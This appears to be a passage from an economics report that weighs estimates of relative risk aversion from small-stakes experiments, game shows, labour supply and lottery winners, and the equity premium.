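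Cox and Sadiraj (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, acknowledge that a person whose utility depends on income and not on wealth would put the same number of dollars into risky assets whether rich or poor, which they find implausible. They therefore propose a third version, in which utility depends on both initial wealth and income, but an extra dollar of one does not affect utility in the same way as an extra dollar of the other.

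Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, accepts utility of income as a description of behaviour but denies that it is a version of expected utility theory. In the standard theory, $5 of existing wealth plus a $15 gain is equivalent to $10 of wealth plus a $10 gain. If people judge gains and losses from a reference point that moves with their wealth, the two can lead to different choices. This reference dependence is a central idea of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, and Rabin had suggested one form of it, loss aversion, as the explanation of his result.

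Cox and Sadiraj also tried to turn the argument against prospect theory. Suppose someone prefers a sure payment of x to an even chance of x − $100 or x + $110, for every x above $100. Then, whether utility is defined over income or wealth, they must prefer a sure $6,000 to an even chance of $4,000 or any other sum, however large. A similar pattern of refusals leads to equally absurd results in prospect theory. Cox and Sadiraj leave open whether anyone has such preferences. Wakker thinks hardly anyone does, since Tversky and Kahneman's own estimates imply that people would choose the gamble once the sure payment reached a couple of hundred dollars. His objection seems right, because an absurd conclusion is a problem for a theory only if people make the choices that lead to it.

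Wakker's dispute with Cox and Sadiraj is partly about which models to call expected utility theory, and it makes little difference to γ. Both sides accept that a utility curve over total wealth leads to absurd results for anyone who turns down small favourable bets at all levels of wealth. A γ estimated from small laboratory bets therefore describes a curve that starts again at zero with each new choice. An economist who uses that γ for savings or share portfolios applies it to a different quantity.

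### Do people turn down such bets at every level of wealth?

Palacios-Huerta and Serrano (2006), in *Rejecting small gambles under expected utility*, question Rabin's premise. Turning down a given bet over a range of wealth puts a lower bound on risk aversion, which they compare with other studies' estimates of γ. Someone who turned down the $110 bet at every level of wealth up to $300,000 would need a γ of about 270 at the top of the range, far above the usual estimates. Palacios-Huerta and Serrano conclude that the paradoxes arise only for empirically irrelevant values of risk aversion.

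As Wakker objects, this reply relies on the usual estimates of γ, which themselves assume expected utility. If people do turn down the $110 bet when offered it, a low γ from other data is no evidence that they would accept it. The low estimate could just as well mean that the same utility curve does not govern both kinds of choice.

A direct test has to vary one person's wealth and see whether they keep rejecting the same bet. Experimenters can't vary wealth by hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Cox and Sadiraj proposed a laboratory substitute in 2008. The participant chooses between a sure amount w and an even chance of w − x or w + y, and the experimenter raises w while keeping x and y fixed. *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?* (Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues, 2013) reported calibration experiments, including sessions in Calcutta and a European casino.

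Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017), in *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, gave 590 students at Georgia State University 28 such choices, with sure amounts from $15 to $135. The students faced one bet, to lose $8 or gain $10, against both a sure $15 and a sure $135. The predicted share of safe choices fell from 68 percent at $15 to 56 percent at $30 and 33 percent at $135. The students were cautious at low amounts and risk neutral or risk seeking at high ones, which does not fit the premise that people always turn such bets down.

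Utility over total wealth explains little of this result, however. A student with $10,000 would have $10,015 after taking the sure payment in one case and $10,135 in the other, and at any constant γ, absolute risk aversion differs by only about 1 percent between those wealth levels. Utility over the payoffs alone explains the change much better. At γ = 1, an even chance of $7 or $25 is worth $13.23, less than the sure $15, while an even chance of $127 or $145 is worth $135.70, slightly more than the sure $135.

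*Asset Integration and Attitudes to Risk* (Andersen, Cox and colleagues, 2016) found a different pattern among 220 adults in Greater Copenhagen, who faced similar choices with sure amounts from 300 to 2,700 kroner (about $45 to $406). Their caution did not decline significantly over this range, so the study could not reject Rabin's premise. A constant γ over the money at stake doesn't fit their answers well either, because it predicts that people will take much more risk at 2,700 kroner than at 300. The answers look more like those of people who measured gains and losses from the sure amount.

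### How much of their wealth people count

To test asset integration directly, economists need to know what the participants own, and most experimenters never ask.

Hans Binswanger published an early study of gambles in rural India in 1981. His estimates of relative risk aversion (γ) were reasonable when he multiplied absolute risk aversion by the size of the gamble, but they had four to six digits when he assumed that every player had 10,000 rupees of wealth and included it in the calculation. He also found that adding 100 rupees of certain gain to the gamble lowered absolute risk aversion as much as adding 10,000 rupees of wealth would, which could not happen if players treated gains and wealth as interchangeable.

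Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, used each person's own income. She gave each of 188 people in rural Paraguay 8,000 guaraníes, two thirds of a day's wages, and let them bet nothing or any multiple of 2,000. A die decided whether they got back 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times the bet, so the average return was 25 percent. For each person she calculated the smallest γ consistent with their bet, setting γ to zero for anyone who bet everything. The average γ depended heavily on what she added to the prize.

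| What counts besides the prize | Average lower bound on γ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.81 |
| One day's income | 1.92 |
| One day's income, with large income risk | 1.22 |
| All future income, with saving | 2,428 |
| All future income, with saving and large income risk | 608 |
| Land, animals and tools | 2,062 |

The estimate of γ rises from 1.92 to 2,428 when players are allowed to save. Someone who must spend the prize that day is betting a large part of the day's consumption, while someone who can save may spread the prize over the rest of their life. At the 17.5 percent annual interest rate that Schechter assumed, a player who can save should take the same risks as one 2,382 times richer who can't. A lower interest rate raises γ further.

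Villagers can save money, so the small values in the table are realistic only if people ignore saving when they bet. One farmer gave Schechter a hint about why they might. He said after the game that he was going to get drunk, because his wife had no claim to these special winnings.

Andersen and colleagues went further by estimating how much of their wealth people count. They asked 442 Danish adults to choose between lotteries 60 times, with prizes up to 6,750 kroner, or about $1,000, and linked the answers to official records of each person's assets and debts. Their utility function combines recorded wealth w with the prize y:

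U(w, y) = [ω·w^ρ + y^ρ]^((1−γ)/ρ) / (1−γ)

The weight ω measures how much wealth counts, and ρ measures how easily wealth and prize money substitute for each other. If both equal 1, the utility function reduces to power utility over w + y, which is full asset integration. If ω is zero, only the prize matters.

The estimated weight on wealth, ω, was 0.00000625. Average net wealth was about 3.07 million kroner, so participants behaved as if they added 19 kroner, or about $3, to the prizes. Individual estimates varied more, but nobody fully integrated their wealth. For 82 percent, the weight was below 0.001, though this share includes people whose estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The records leave out cash, private companies and future earnings, but including them would raise total wealth and make 19 kroner an even smaller share of it.

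With such a small weight on wealth, one function can describe choices over both modest and large prizes. The estimated function implies that anyone with less than 35 million kroner of wealth would take a sure 75 kroner over an even chance of 190 kroner or nothing, yet it gives plausible valuations for most large lotteries. Some of its valuations are still implausible. For a person with 307 kroner of wealth, a small chance of 5,000 kroner can have a certainty equivalent of less than a thousandth of its average payoff.

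The other risks in people's lives give another reason to think that they judge small bets separately. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2020) considers a person who already faces uncertainty, perhaps from investments. If this background risk is large enough, adding a small favourable bet can raise the chance of ending up above any given level of wealth. Anyone who prefers more money to less should then accept the bet, whatever their utility function. For a bet to lose $10 or gain $11, a background risk of a few hundred dollars can be enough.

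Mu and colleagues prove that, with plausible background risk, no theory of choice, including expected utility and prospect theory, can combine aversion to small gambles, a preference for better chances of more money, and attention to background risk. Someone who faces such risk, turns down small favourable bets and prefers better chances of more money must therefore be ignoring the background risk.

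### Stakes as large as a person's wealth

Whether γ is defined over the prize or over total wealth matters less as the stakes grow. With $50,000 of existing wealth, a $500,000 prize makes up ten elevenths of the total, so the two values of γ differ by only about a tenth.

A contestant on a television game show might own €50,000 and have an even chance of winning €500,000 or nothing. If the lowest price they would accept for that chance is €115,800, their γ over total wealth is 1. If the economist has mistaken their wealth and they own €100,000, the correct γ is about 1.3. In row 6 of the Holt-Laury list, correcting the same mistake would raise γ from 15,000 to 30,000.

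In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity* (1997), Barsky, Juster and colleagues studied such large gambles by asking thousands of Americans, mostly in their fifties, to imagine a secure job that paid their current family income for life. They could exchange it for an equally good job that had an even chance of doubling their income for life and an even chance of cutting it by a third. People who accepted then considered a possible cut of a half, and people who declined considered a cut of a fifth. With power utility over income, each cut corresponds to a value of γ at which a person would be indifferent between the two jobs. For a cut of a third, that value is 2, because doubling gives a utility of −1/2 and the cut gives −3/2, which average −1, the utility of the present income.

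| Answer | γ | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a possible cut of a half | below 1 | 13% |
| Accepts a cut of a third but not a half | 1 to 2 | 11% |
| Accepts a cut of a fifth but not a third | 2 to 3.8 | 12% |
| Declines all three | above 3.8 | 65% |

After allowing for errors in the answers, Barsky and colleagues put the average of 1/γ at about 0.24, which corresponds to a γ of about 4. The questions cannot separate a γ of 5 from one of 48, since both fall in the last group, but 48 would be extreme. A person with that γ would decline a gamble with even chances of doubling their income for life and cutting it by 1.5 percent.

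The choices in this survey were hypothetical, and people tend to take more risks with imaginary money, so the true γ might be higher. But the question asked people to give up a job they already had, and some may have declined out of attachment to it.

Schechter reports two estimates of γ that use a person's annual income as their wealth. Robert Gertner's 1993 study of the American game show *Card Sharks*, which offered large real stakes, gives a value in the high single digits, and Alma Cohen and Liran Einav's study of deductibles in Israeli car insurance gives one in double digits. Gertner also found signs that contestants treated each bet separately from their earlier winnings.

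Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi studied *Affari Tuoi*, the Italian version of *Deal or No Deal*. Each contestant has a sealed box containing between one cent and €500,000. As other boxes are opened and their prizes ruled out, the contestant decides whether to sell. Bombardini and Trebbi found contestants close to risk neutral when the remaining prizes were small and risk averse when they were large, with a γ of around 1. This is roughly the pattern that utility over total wealth predicts, and the opposite of what Rabin assumed about small bets. However, a contestant with a few hundred euros left to play for may see that sum as trivial next to the prizes already eliminated.

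Putting these estimates on the scale of wealth or lifetime income shows how strongly γ depends on the stakes.

| Choice | Amount at risk | γ over wealth or income |
|---|---|---|
| Holt-Laury list, row 6 | Less than $4 | 15,000 |
| Holt-Laury list, row 7 at 90 times the stakes | Up to $346.50 | 290 |
| Car insurance deductibles | Modest | Double digits |
| *Card Sharks* | Large | High single digits |
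| Job gambles | A fifth to a half of income for life | About 4 |
| *Affari Tuoi* | Up to €500,000 | About 1 |

The first two rows assume wealth of $50,000, and the insurance and *Card Sharks* figures use a year's income. A broader measure of wealth would raise all four estimates. If falling marginal utility of wealth alone explained these choices, γ would not drop by a factor of thousands as the stakes rose. The last two rows are the best evidence of how quickly marginal utility falls, because the amounts are large enough to change how a person lives. Their estimates still differ by a factor of about four, which may be partly because people who volunteer for a television game show are probably less risk-averse than a cross-section of Americans in their fifties.

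## Estimates from labour supply

A pay rise that lasts a whole career changes how a person lives more than most gambles do, and it involves no risk. If extra money quickly became less valuable as people got richer, they would work much less after such a rise. Their hours actually change little, and Chetty used this to set an upper bound on γ.

### What an hour of work is worth

Suppose someone lives entirely on their earnings and their hourly wage doubles. If they keep the same hours, their consumption doubles too. At γ = 1, each dollar is then worth half as much to them, so an hour of work, which now earns twice as many dollars, is worth the same as before. At γ = 2, each dollar is worth a quarter as much, so the hour is worth half as much as before. At γ = 0.5, the hour is worth 1.4 times as much.

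A 1 percent wage rise increases hourly earnings by 1 percent, but it also raises consumption by 1 percent, which cuts the value of each dollar by γ percent, where γ is relative risk aversion. The benefit of working an extra hour therefore changes by 1 − γ percent.

People work until the pay from another hour is no longer worth the effort and lost free time. If consumption doesn't affect how they value effort and free time, higher wages lead them to work more hours when γ is below 1 and fewer when γ is above 1. At γ = 48, a 1 percent wage rise would make an hour of work worth 37 percent less to the worker.

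A rise in hourly pay encourages people to work more (the substitution effect), but it also makes each dollar worth less to them, which encourages them to work less (the income effect). The income effect is large when relative risk aversion, γ, is high. Economists can measure both effects.

### From hours to γ

Most households also have unearned income, such as interest or rent, and for one spouse the other's pay counts as unearned. If y is unearned income, w the wage and l hours of work, consumption is c = y + wl. In Chetty's model, c and l are lifetime totals, so the relevant wage changes are permanent.

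One more dollar of unearned income raises consumption by the fraction 1/c. That lowers marginal utility, and with it the benefit of work, by the fraction γ/c. The effect on hours depends on the compensated wage elasticity, e, which measures how strongly people respond to the benefit of work. If a 1 percent wage rise comes with a cut in unearned income that keeps consumption the same at the old hours, marginal utility at those hours does not change. The benefit of an hour of work therefore rises by the full 1 percent, and hours rise by e percent.

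The extra dollar of unearned income therefore reduces hours by the fraction e·γ/c. Multiplying by earnings, wl, gives the amount of earnings the person gives up, m = e·γ·wl/c. Solving for γ gives Chetty's formula:

γ = (1 + y/wl) × m/e

The formula uses only three numbers: the ratio of unearned to earned income, the earnings people give up per extra dollar of unearned income, and the compensated wage elasticity. It does not assume power utility or any other specific utility function.

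Thomas MaCurdy's 1981 study of married men provides an example. He estimated that 1 percent more unearned income reduced hours by 0.020 percent and that the compensated wage elasticity was 0.130. He did not report the ratio of unearned to earned income, so Chetty assumed one half, roughly the ratio of capital income to labour income in the United States. With that ratio, a fall of 0.020 percent in hours amounts to 4 cents of earnings per extra dollar. The result is

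γ = 1.5 × 0.04 ÷ 0.130 = 0.46

The same calculation can start from the elasticity for unearned income, which gives 3 × 0.020 ÷ 0.130, or about 0.46. MaCurdy's men worked only a little less when they had more unearned income, relative to how much they responded to wages, so the value of extra money must have declined slowly as their income rose.

### Consumption when people lose their jobs

This derivation assumed that the value of a dollar does not depend on how much a person works. Labour supply data cannot test that assumption, because they show only how people rank combinations of consumption and work, and different utility functions can produce the same ranking.

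Suppose one person has the utility function ln c + ln(1 − l) and another has −1/[c(1 − l)], where l is the share of their available time that they work. Both functions rank every combination of c and l the same way. Without unearned income, both people work half their available time whatever the wage. But γ is 1 for the first person and 2 for the second.

The two people differ in how much they value money when they are out of work. The first values a dollar the same with or without a job, while the second values it more when working, perhaps because they have to pay for commuting and have no time to cook. Economists call consumption and work complements for the second person. If both people could insure themselves fully against losing their jobs, the first would keep consumption the same after a job loss and the second would let it fall by 29 percent.

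The fall in consumption after a job loss therefore indicates how much to adjust γ. If consumption falls by d percent for every 1 percent fall in hours, the formula becomes

γ = (1 + y/wl) × m/e ÷ [1 − (1 + y/wl) × d]

Studies by John Cochrane and Jonathan Gruber in the 1990s found that job loss cut consumption by less than 10 percent. Even this figure is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes cuts that people make only because they lack insurance. Later studies found no fall in consumption among people who had savings before they lost their jobs, and smaller falls where unemployment benefits were higher.

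The formula needs the response of consumption to a permanent change in work, but most job losses are temporary. People who lose a job may be slow to change their habits or may expect to find another soon, so Chetty also looked at disability and retirement. Food consumption fell by 11 percent in the year a long-term disability began, and total consumption was at most 10 percent lower over the following five years. Spending at retirement fell by less than 15 percent. In Indonesia, illnesses that led to job loss cut consumption by up to 20 percent, but the study attributed almost all of that to poor insurance.

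Chetty chose an upper limit of 15 percent. If unearned income is half of earnings, this limit raises γ by 29 percent, which takes MaCurdy's estimate from 0.46 to 0.60.

### Thirty-three estimates

Chetty applied the formula to 33 sets of published elasticities.

| Kind of evidence | Sets | Mean γ, no complementarity | Mean γ, 15 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
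| Decisions whether to work at all | 2 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Earnings after tax reforms | 2 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Long-run trends and comparisons between countries | 3 | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| All | 33 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Without complementarity, the estimates range from 0.15, for low-income married women deciding whether to take a job, to 1.78, from Edward Prescott's comparison of working hours across countries. Only three exceed 1.25. Chetty thought a study of British women's responses to tax reforms handled the statistical problems best. Its estimate is 0.93, or 1.66 with the 15 percent limit.

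The evidence is less varied than the count of 33 implies, because 20 of the sets come from one survey, by Richard Blundell and MaCurdy. They share a single line in the table, with γ = 0.63, and Chetty counted that line 20 times in the mean. Weighting the 14 lines equally would raise the means from 0.71 and 0.97 to 0.82 and 1.18.

The two tax-reform estimates also seem to contain an error. Chetty took the income effect from a study of lottery winners, which found that earnings fell by 11 cents for each extra dollar, but treated 0.11 as an elasticity. This doubles the two values of γ. Correcting them lowers the overall mean by only 0.01, because they are two of 33 values.

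Neither point moves the overall result far from Chetty's central estimate of about 1.

### What a γ above 2 would require

Economists disagree about the size of labour supply elasticities, yet nearly all published sets of estimates imply a low γ, because γ depends on the ratio between the income effect and the substitution effect. Both effects may be much larger in one study than in another and still nearly cancel out in each, leaving hours roughly unchanged when wages rise.

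If they cancel exactly and unearned income is half of earnings, γ is 1.5. Chetty calculated γ for other ratios.

| Income effect of a wage rise ÷ substitution effect | γ, no complementarity | γ, 15 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 1.66 | 2.49 | 3.21 |

Chetty based his ceiling of 2 on evidence in which the ratio goes no higher than about 1.33. The ceiling is not strict, because a ratio of 1.33 with the 15 percent limit gives a γ of 2.57, and two of the long-run estimates exceed 2 once complementarity is allowed for.

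A γ of 10 or more is much harder to reconcile with the data. If γ were 10, the income effect would have to be nearly seven times the substitution effect. With a compensated elasticity of 0.2, a 1 percent wage rise would then cut hours by more than 1 percent, so earnings would fall.

The income effect also has a limit, because someone who gave up more than a dollar of earnings for each extra dollar of unearned income would consume less after getting richer. If nobody does this and consumption and work are not complements, γ cannot exceed 1.5/e. A γ of 48 would require an elasticity e of about 0.03 or less, but Chetty notes that most studies find more than 0.2.

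### A century of falling hours

Average working hours have fallen over the long run, which suggests that the income effect is somewhat larger than the substitution effect. According to figures from Casey Mulligan, total hours worked in the United States fell by 25 percent over the twentieth century while real hourly wages rose roughly eightfold.

Chetty divided the 25 percent fall in hours by the 700 percent rise in wages to get a wage elasticity of −0.035. He doubled it to −0.07 in case work had become less tiring. Combined with a compensated elasticity of 0.2, this gave γ = 2. But an elasticity of −0.035, compounded over that rise in wages, would reduce hours by only 7 percent. A 25 percent fall requires an elasticity of about −0.14. In Chetty's formula, this gives a γ of 2.5 when the compensated elasticity is 0.2 and about 2 when it is 0.4.

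Another feature of the calculation pushes the other way. Chetty's formula holds unearned income fixed while wages rise, but over a century the two grew roughly in step. If they grow in proportion, each 1 percent rise in wages raises consumption by 1 percent, and the benefit of work shifts by 1 − γ percent, as in the simple case. The fall in hours then implies

γ = 1 + 0.14/e

γ is 1.7 if the compensated elasticity is 0.2 and 1.35 if it is 0.4. With these two corrections, the century trend is compatible with a γ between 1 and 2, before any allowance for complementarity.

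Boppart and Krusell (2020), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, found a steeper trend in data for many countries. Hours fell by a little under 0.5 percent a year, or by about half over 150 years. If wages grew by about 2 percent a year, as in Mulligan's figures, the elasticity of hours with respect to wages is about −0.22. The same calculation then gives a γ of 2.1 for a compensated elasticity of 0.2 and 1.55 for 0.4.

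Hours worked in the United States did not fall after the Second World War. Macroeconomists often choose utility functions that keep hours constant as wages grow, which means logarithmic utility (γ = 1) if there is no complementarity between consumption and work. Boppart and Krusell regard the postwar American record as an exception, and their utility functions have an income effect that slightly outweighs the substitution effect, which puts γ a little above 1.

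### Lottery winners

The income effect is the harder of the two to measure. Unearned income may lead people to work less, but people who work a lot may also have more unearned income because they have saved more. Lottery prizes avoid this problem because chance decides who wins.

Guido Imbens and co-authors surveyed Massachusetts lottery players in a 2001 study. Most of the prizes arrived in yearly instalments over 20 years, so they were close to the unearned income in the formula. Winners reduced their earnings by about 11 cents per dollar of prize money.

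*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) uses official records to follow about 200,000 Swedish lottery players. It compares people who had the same chance of winning a given prize, such as holders of the same number of tickets. A prize of a million kronor, about $140,000, reduced yearly earnings before tax by 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 percent of the average, and the effect lasted more than ten years. Most of the fall came from shorter hours, not lower wages.

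Cesarini and colleagues estimated the lifetime response to a lottery win by fitting a model of work, saving and retirement. In the model, 20-year-old winners give up 17 cents of take-home pay over their lives for each extra dollar, and 60-year-olds give up 4 cents. The average is 8.3 cents. Winners' spouses also worked less, which made the household's total drop in earnings 23 percent larger.

Golosov, Graber and colleagues found a much larger response in the United States in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (2024). They used tax records from 1999 to 2016 to compare lottery winners with people who won in later years. After spreading each prize over the winner's remaining life, they found that an extra dollar a year reduced earnings by 52 cents. Taxes on earnings fell by 11 cents, so households lost about 42 cents of take-home pay and consumed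 the other 58 cents of the dollar. Earnings fell by 31 cents in the poorest quarter of households and by 67 cents in the richest.

Golosov and colleagues attribute the lower results of earlier American studies to measures that understated the fall in earnings and overstated the wealth winners received. The American studies agree when they use the same measures. The Swedish and Dutch responses remain clearly smaller, so the difference between countries may be real.

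### Cash transfers

Trials of guaranteed income are a second source of random unearned income. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues reported on 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others who received $50 a month. The larger payment, worth an extra $11,400 a year, reduced recipients' income from other sources by about $2,000 a year, or about 18 cents per extra dollar. Vivalt and colleagues called this a moderate effect on labour supply and found no other productive activity that made up for it.

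The lifetime response is also 18 cents if recipients' earnings return to normal when the payments stop, but it is larger if people who left work find it hard to return.

Smaller trials give a less clear result. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, collected 30 randomised trials from the United States and found that the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. Taken literally, this would make γ negative. But the four largest trials account for 55 percent of all recipients, so most of the other 26 are small and their results are uncertain. The formula also leaves out that a payment can help a poor person take a job, for instance by covering a car repair. In addition, the share of people in work does not measure the hours they work.

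### Does the ceiling of 2 survive?

The values of γ in the next table were calculated for this report using Chetty's formula and his assumption that unearned income is half of earnings. The first two columns of results use a compensated elasticity of 0.31, the average in Michael Keane's 2011 survey. The last column uses 0.2, which Chetty considered near the bottom of the usual range.

| Evidence | Earnings given up per extra dollar | γ, elasticity 0.31 | γ, elasticity 0.31 and 15 percent limit | γ, elasticity 0.2 and 15 percent limit |
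|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cesarini and colleagues, Sweden | 8.3 cents | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Imbens and co-authors, Massachusetts | 11 cents | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Vivalt and colleagues, two US states | 18 cents | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Golosov and colleagues, United States | 42 cents | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.0 |

Three of the four sources give estimates of γ below 2, even with the assumptions that favour a high value. The fourth, which has the best American data, gives 2 with the average elasticity and more than 2 with the other elasticities. Most of the evidence therefore fits the ceiling of 2, but a limit of about 4 is safer.

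The largest figures in the table probably overstate γ. Golosov and colleagues' percentages imply that winners had earned about $32,000 per adult before tax and consumed about $29,000, so they had much less unearned income than Chetty's ratio implies. With the winners' consumption and earnings, the formula gives about 1.5 instead of 2.0 at the average elasticity.

The elasticity also comes from different people, who faced much smaller changes. A large prize may lead someone to quit their job, while a modest tax cut may not be worth the trouble of asking for different hours. Combining the two responses makes the income effect look too large relative to the substitution effect, and γ too high. Chetty argues that obstacles such as fixed working hours dampen both effects equally and so leave their ratio unchanged, but that is more plausible within one study than across studies.

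On the other hand, the Swedish study's own estimate of the compensated elasticity is only 0.1, which would make γ about 1.2 for Sweden and 6 for the American winners. But that elasticity comes from a model that assumes a form of logarithmic utility, so using it to estimate γ is partly circular. It's also doubtful whether it applies to Americans, whose response to unearned income is several times as large.

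Responses to smaller American prizes are even harder to interpret. Winners of $30,000 to $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 per $100 won, compared with $2.30 for all winners. If these winners spread their prizes over their lives in the same way as winners overall, they would have given up more than a dollar of earnings before tax for each dollar the prize added to their yearly income. Perhaps they spent the money faster, or used it to leave jobs they disliked.

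Even the American lottery data are inconsistent with the values of γ that economists obtain from stock returns. If earnings fall by 42 cents per dollar, γ = 48 would require a compensated elasticity of about 0.013, so a 10 percent wage rise, with the income effect removed, would add about three minutes to a 40-hour week.

### Working more after a loss

The γ in Chetty's formula describes a person's dislike of risk when their hours are fixed. Someone who can choose their hours can protect part of their consumption after a financial loss by working more or retiring later, so they should be less averse to gambles over wealth than someone with the same γ whose hours are fixed.

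Swanson (2011), in *Risk Aversion and the Labor Margin in Dynamic Equilibrium Models*, worked out how much less. His example is a household with the utility function

c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) − η·l^(1+χ)/(1+χ)

The second term is the dislike of work. The constant η sets its overall strength, and χ is the percentage by which the cost of an extra hour rises when hours rise by 1 percent. After a loss, the household adjusts until the benefit of an extra hour again equals its cost, so for each 1 percent cut in consumption it works γ/χ percent more. If it lives on its earnings, the share of each lost dollar that comes out of consumption is 1/(1 + γ/χ). Multiplying γ by this share gives the household's effective risk aversion:

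1/(1/γ + 1/χ)

With γ = 2 and χ = 1.5, the household cuts consumption by 43 cents for each dollar it loses and makes up the other 57 cents by working more. Effective risk aversion is 0.86, less than half of γ. If χ is zero, each extra hour of work is as unpleasant as the one before, so the household makes up the whole loss by working and is risk neutral over small gambles. If χ is very large, hours hardly change and effective risk aversion is close to γ.

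People cannot always find extra work when they want it. Swanson (2019), in *Implications of Labor Market Frictions for Risk Aversion and Risk Premia*, added the time it takes to find a job. If s is the monthly chance of losing a job, f the monthly chance that an unemployed person finds one, and r the monthly rate at which the household discounts the future, effective risk aversion for a household that lives on its earnings is

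γ ÷ [1 + (γ/χ) × (s + f)/(r + s + f)]

The last fraction measures how flexible the labour market is, from 0 for fixed hours to 1 for hours that adjust immediately. In the United States, with s = 0.019, f = 0.282 and r = 0.007, the fraction is 0.977.

| Labour market | Monthly chance of finding a job | Effective risk aversion, γ = 2 and χ = 1.5 | Effective risk aversion, γ = 10 and χ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
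| Fixed hours | | 2 | 10 |
| Italy | 1.3% | 1.03 | 2.61 |
| Germany | 3.5% | 0.94 | 2.26 |
| United Kingdom | 5.6% | 0.91 | 2.17 |
| United States | 28.2% | 0.87 | 2.04 |

Even in Italy, where finding a job takes years on average, effective risk aversion is much closer to the flexible case than to the fixed one, because the household in the model is patient and the wait is the only harm it suffers. Swanson points out that limits on borrowing and the loss of skills during unemployment would make the delay more harmful, so the figures for Europe are probably too low. Retired people, who may be unable to return to work, are closer to the fixed case.

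Households in Swanson's model respond symmetrically to gains and losses, so the lottery studies can be used to check these values. The household with γ = 2 and χ = 1.5 would give up 57 cents of earnings per extra dollar, which is more than the American winners did and far more than the Swedish ones. Multiplying γ by the share of each extra dollar that winners consumed gives an effective risk aversion of 0.58γ for the United States and about 0.92γ for Sweden, so a γ of 2 would become 1.2 or 1.8. Flexible hours therefore lower effective risk aversion, but probably by less than in Swanson's examples.

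Swanson also compared job markets and share ownership across countries. In 1998, 49 percent of American households held shares, compared with 19 percent in Germany and Italy, where jobs were much harder to find. The pattern fits the model, but the predicted difference in risk aversion, 0.87 against 0.94 or 1.03, seems too small to explain the gap. Swanson acknowledges that European investors also faced higher fees and less liquid markets.

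Flexible hours make the high average return on stocks harder to explain with expected utility, because households that can work more after a crash should need less compensation for holding shares. To produce a sizeable equity premium in his model, Swanson had to set both γ and χ to 100, which makes effective risk aversion roughly 50.

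## Estimates from stock returns and consumption

The usual estimate of γ from stock returns is about 48. Economists infer it from a model of the whole economy, not from anyone's choices between gambles. The model has a single household that consumes the national average, and the estimate is the γ at which that household would willingly hold both stocks and bills at their historical returns.

### Why stocks should pay more than bills

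People can move consumption from this year to next by buying either stocks or Treasury bills. The value of each asset depends partly on when it pays, because an extra dollar is worth more in a bad year, when consumption is low and marginal utility is high. People buy insurance for this reason, even though policies on average pay back less than they cost. Stocks tend to pay well in good years, when consumption is high, so people will hold them only if they return more than bills on average.

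An extra dollar is worth more in a bad year than in a good one, and the difference grows with relative risk aversion, γ. Suppose consumption per person is equally likely to grow by 5.4 percent or fall by 1.8 percent, which matches the average and variability of American growth between 1889 and 1978. At γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth 15 percent more in the bad year than in the good year. At γ = 10 it is worth about twice as much, and at γ = 48 about 30 times as much.

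In this theory, investors require a premium on a share only for its covariance with consumption, the tendency of its return and consumption to rise and fall together. A share whose price was volatile but unrelated to consumption would not need to return more than a bill on average.

### The consumption Euler equation

Suppose the household considers buying one more share at price p. It gives up p units of consumption now, each worth u′(c). Next year it sells the share for p′, collects a dividend d′ and consumes the proceeds. If the expected benefit exceeded the cost, the household would buy more shares, and if it fell short, the household would sell some. At the best choice the two are equal:

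p·u′(c) = β·E[(p′ + d′)·u′(c′)]

E stands for the probability-weighted average. The discount factor β measures patience. At β = 0.99, the household values utility next year 1 percent less than the same utility now.

With power utility, u′(c′)/u′(c) equals x^(−γ), where x is next year's consumption divided by this year's. Dividing the equation by p·u′(c) gives one condition for stocks and, by the same reasoning, one for bills:

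Stocks: 1 = β·E[x^(−γ)·R_e]

Bills: 1 = β·E[x^(−γ)]·R_f

R_e and R_f are what a dollar in each asset grows to in a year, so a 7 percent return is 1.07.

Mehra and Prescott (2003), in *The Equity Premium in Retrospect*, add two assumptions that lead to a simple formula. One is that the only share is a claim to everything the economy produces, all of which the household consumes, so dividends and consumption are the same thing. The other is that growth is independent from year to year and lognormal, meaning that ln x has a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². Every year then looks like the last, the share price is always the same multiple of the dividend, and the return on the share is proportional to growth. Substituting this into the two conditions gives

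E[R_e]/R_f = E[x]·E[x^(−γ)] / E[x^(1−γ)]

For a lognormal x, the average of x^k is exp(kμ + k²σ²/2). With k equal to 1, −γ and 1 − γ in turn, the terms in μ cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

ln E[R_e] − ln R_f = ½σ²·[1 + γ² − (1 − γ)²] = γσ²

The log equity premium is γ times the variance of consumption growth.

### The American figures for 1889 to 1978

Mehra and Prescott's original 1985 paper, which named the equity premium puzzle, used 90 years of American data.

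| Quantity, after inflation | Value |
|---|---|
| Average return on stocks | 6.98% |
| Average return on bills | 0.80% |
| Average growth of consumption per person | 1.8% |
| Standard deviation of that growth | 3.6% |

The variance of log growth is ln[1 + (0.036/1.018)²], or 0.00125, and its mean is 0.0172. The formula then gives

γ = (ln 1.0698 − ln 1.008)/0.00125 = 0.0595/0.00125 = 47.6

γ is so large because consumption varies so little from year to year. Each extra percentage point of premium adds about 8 to it.

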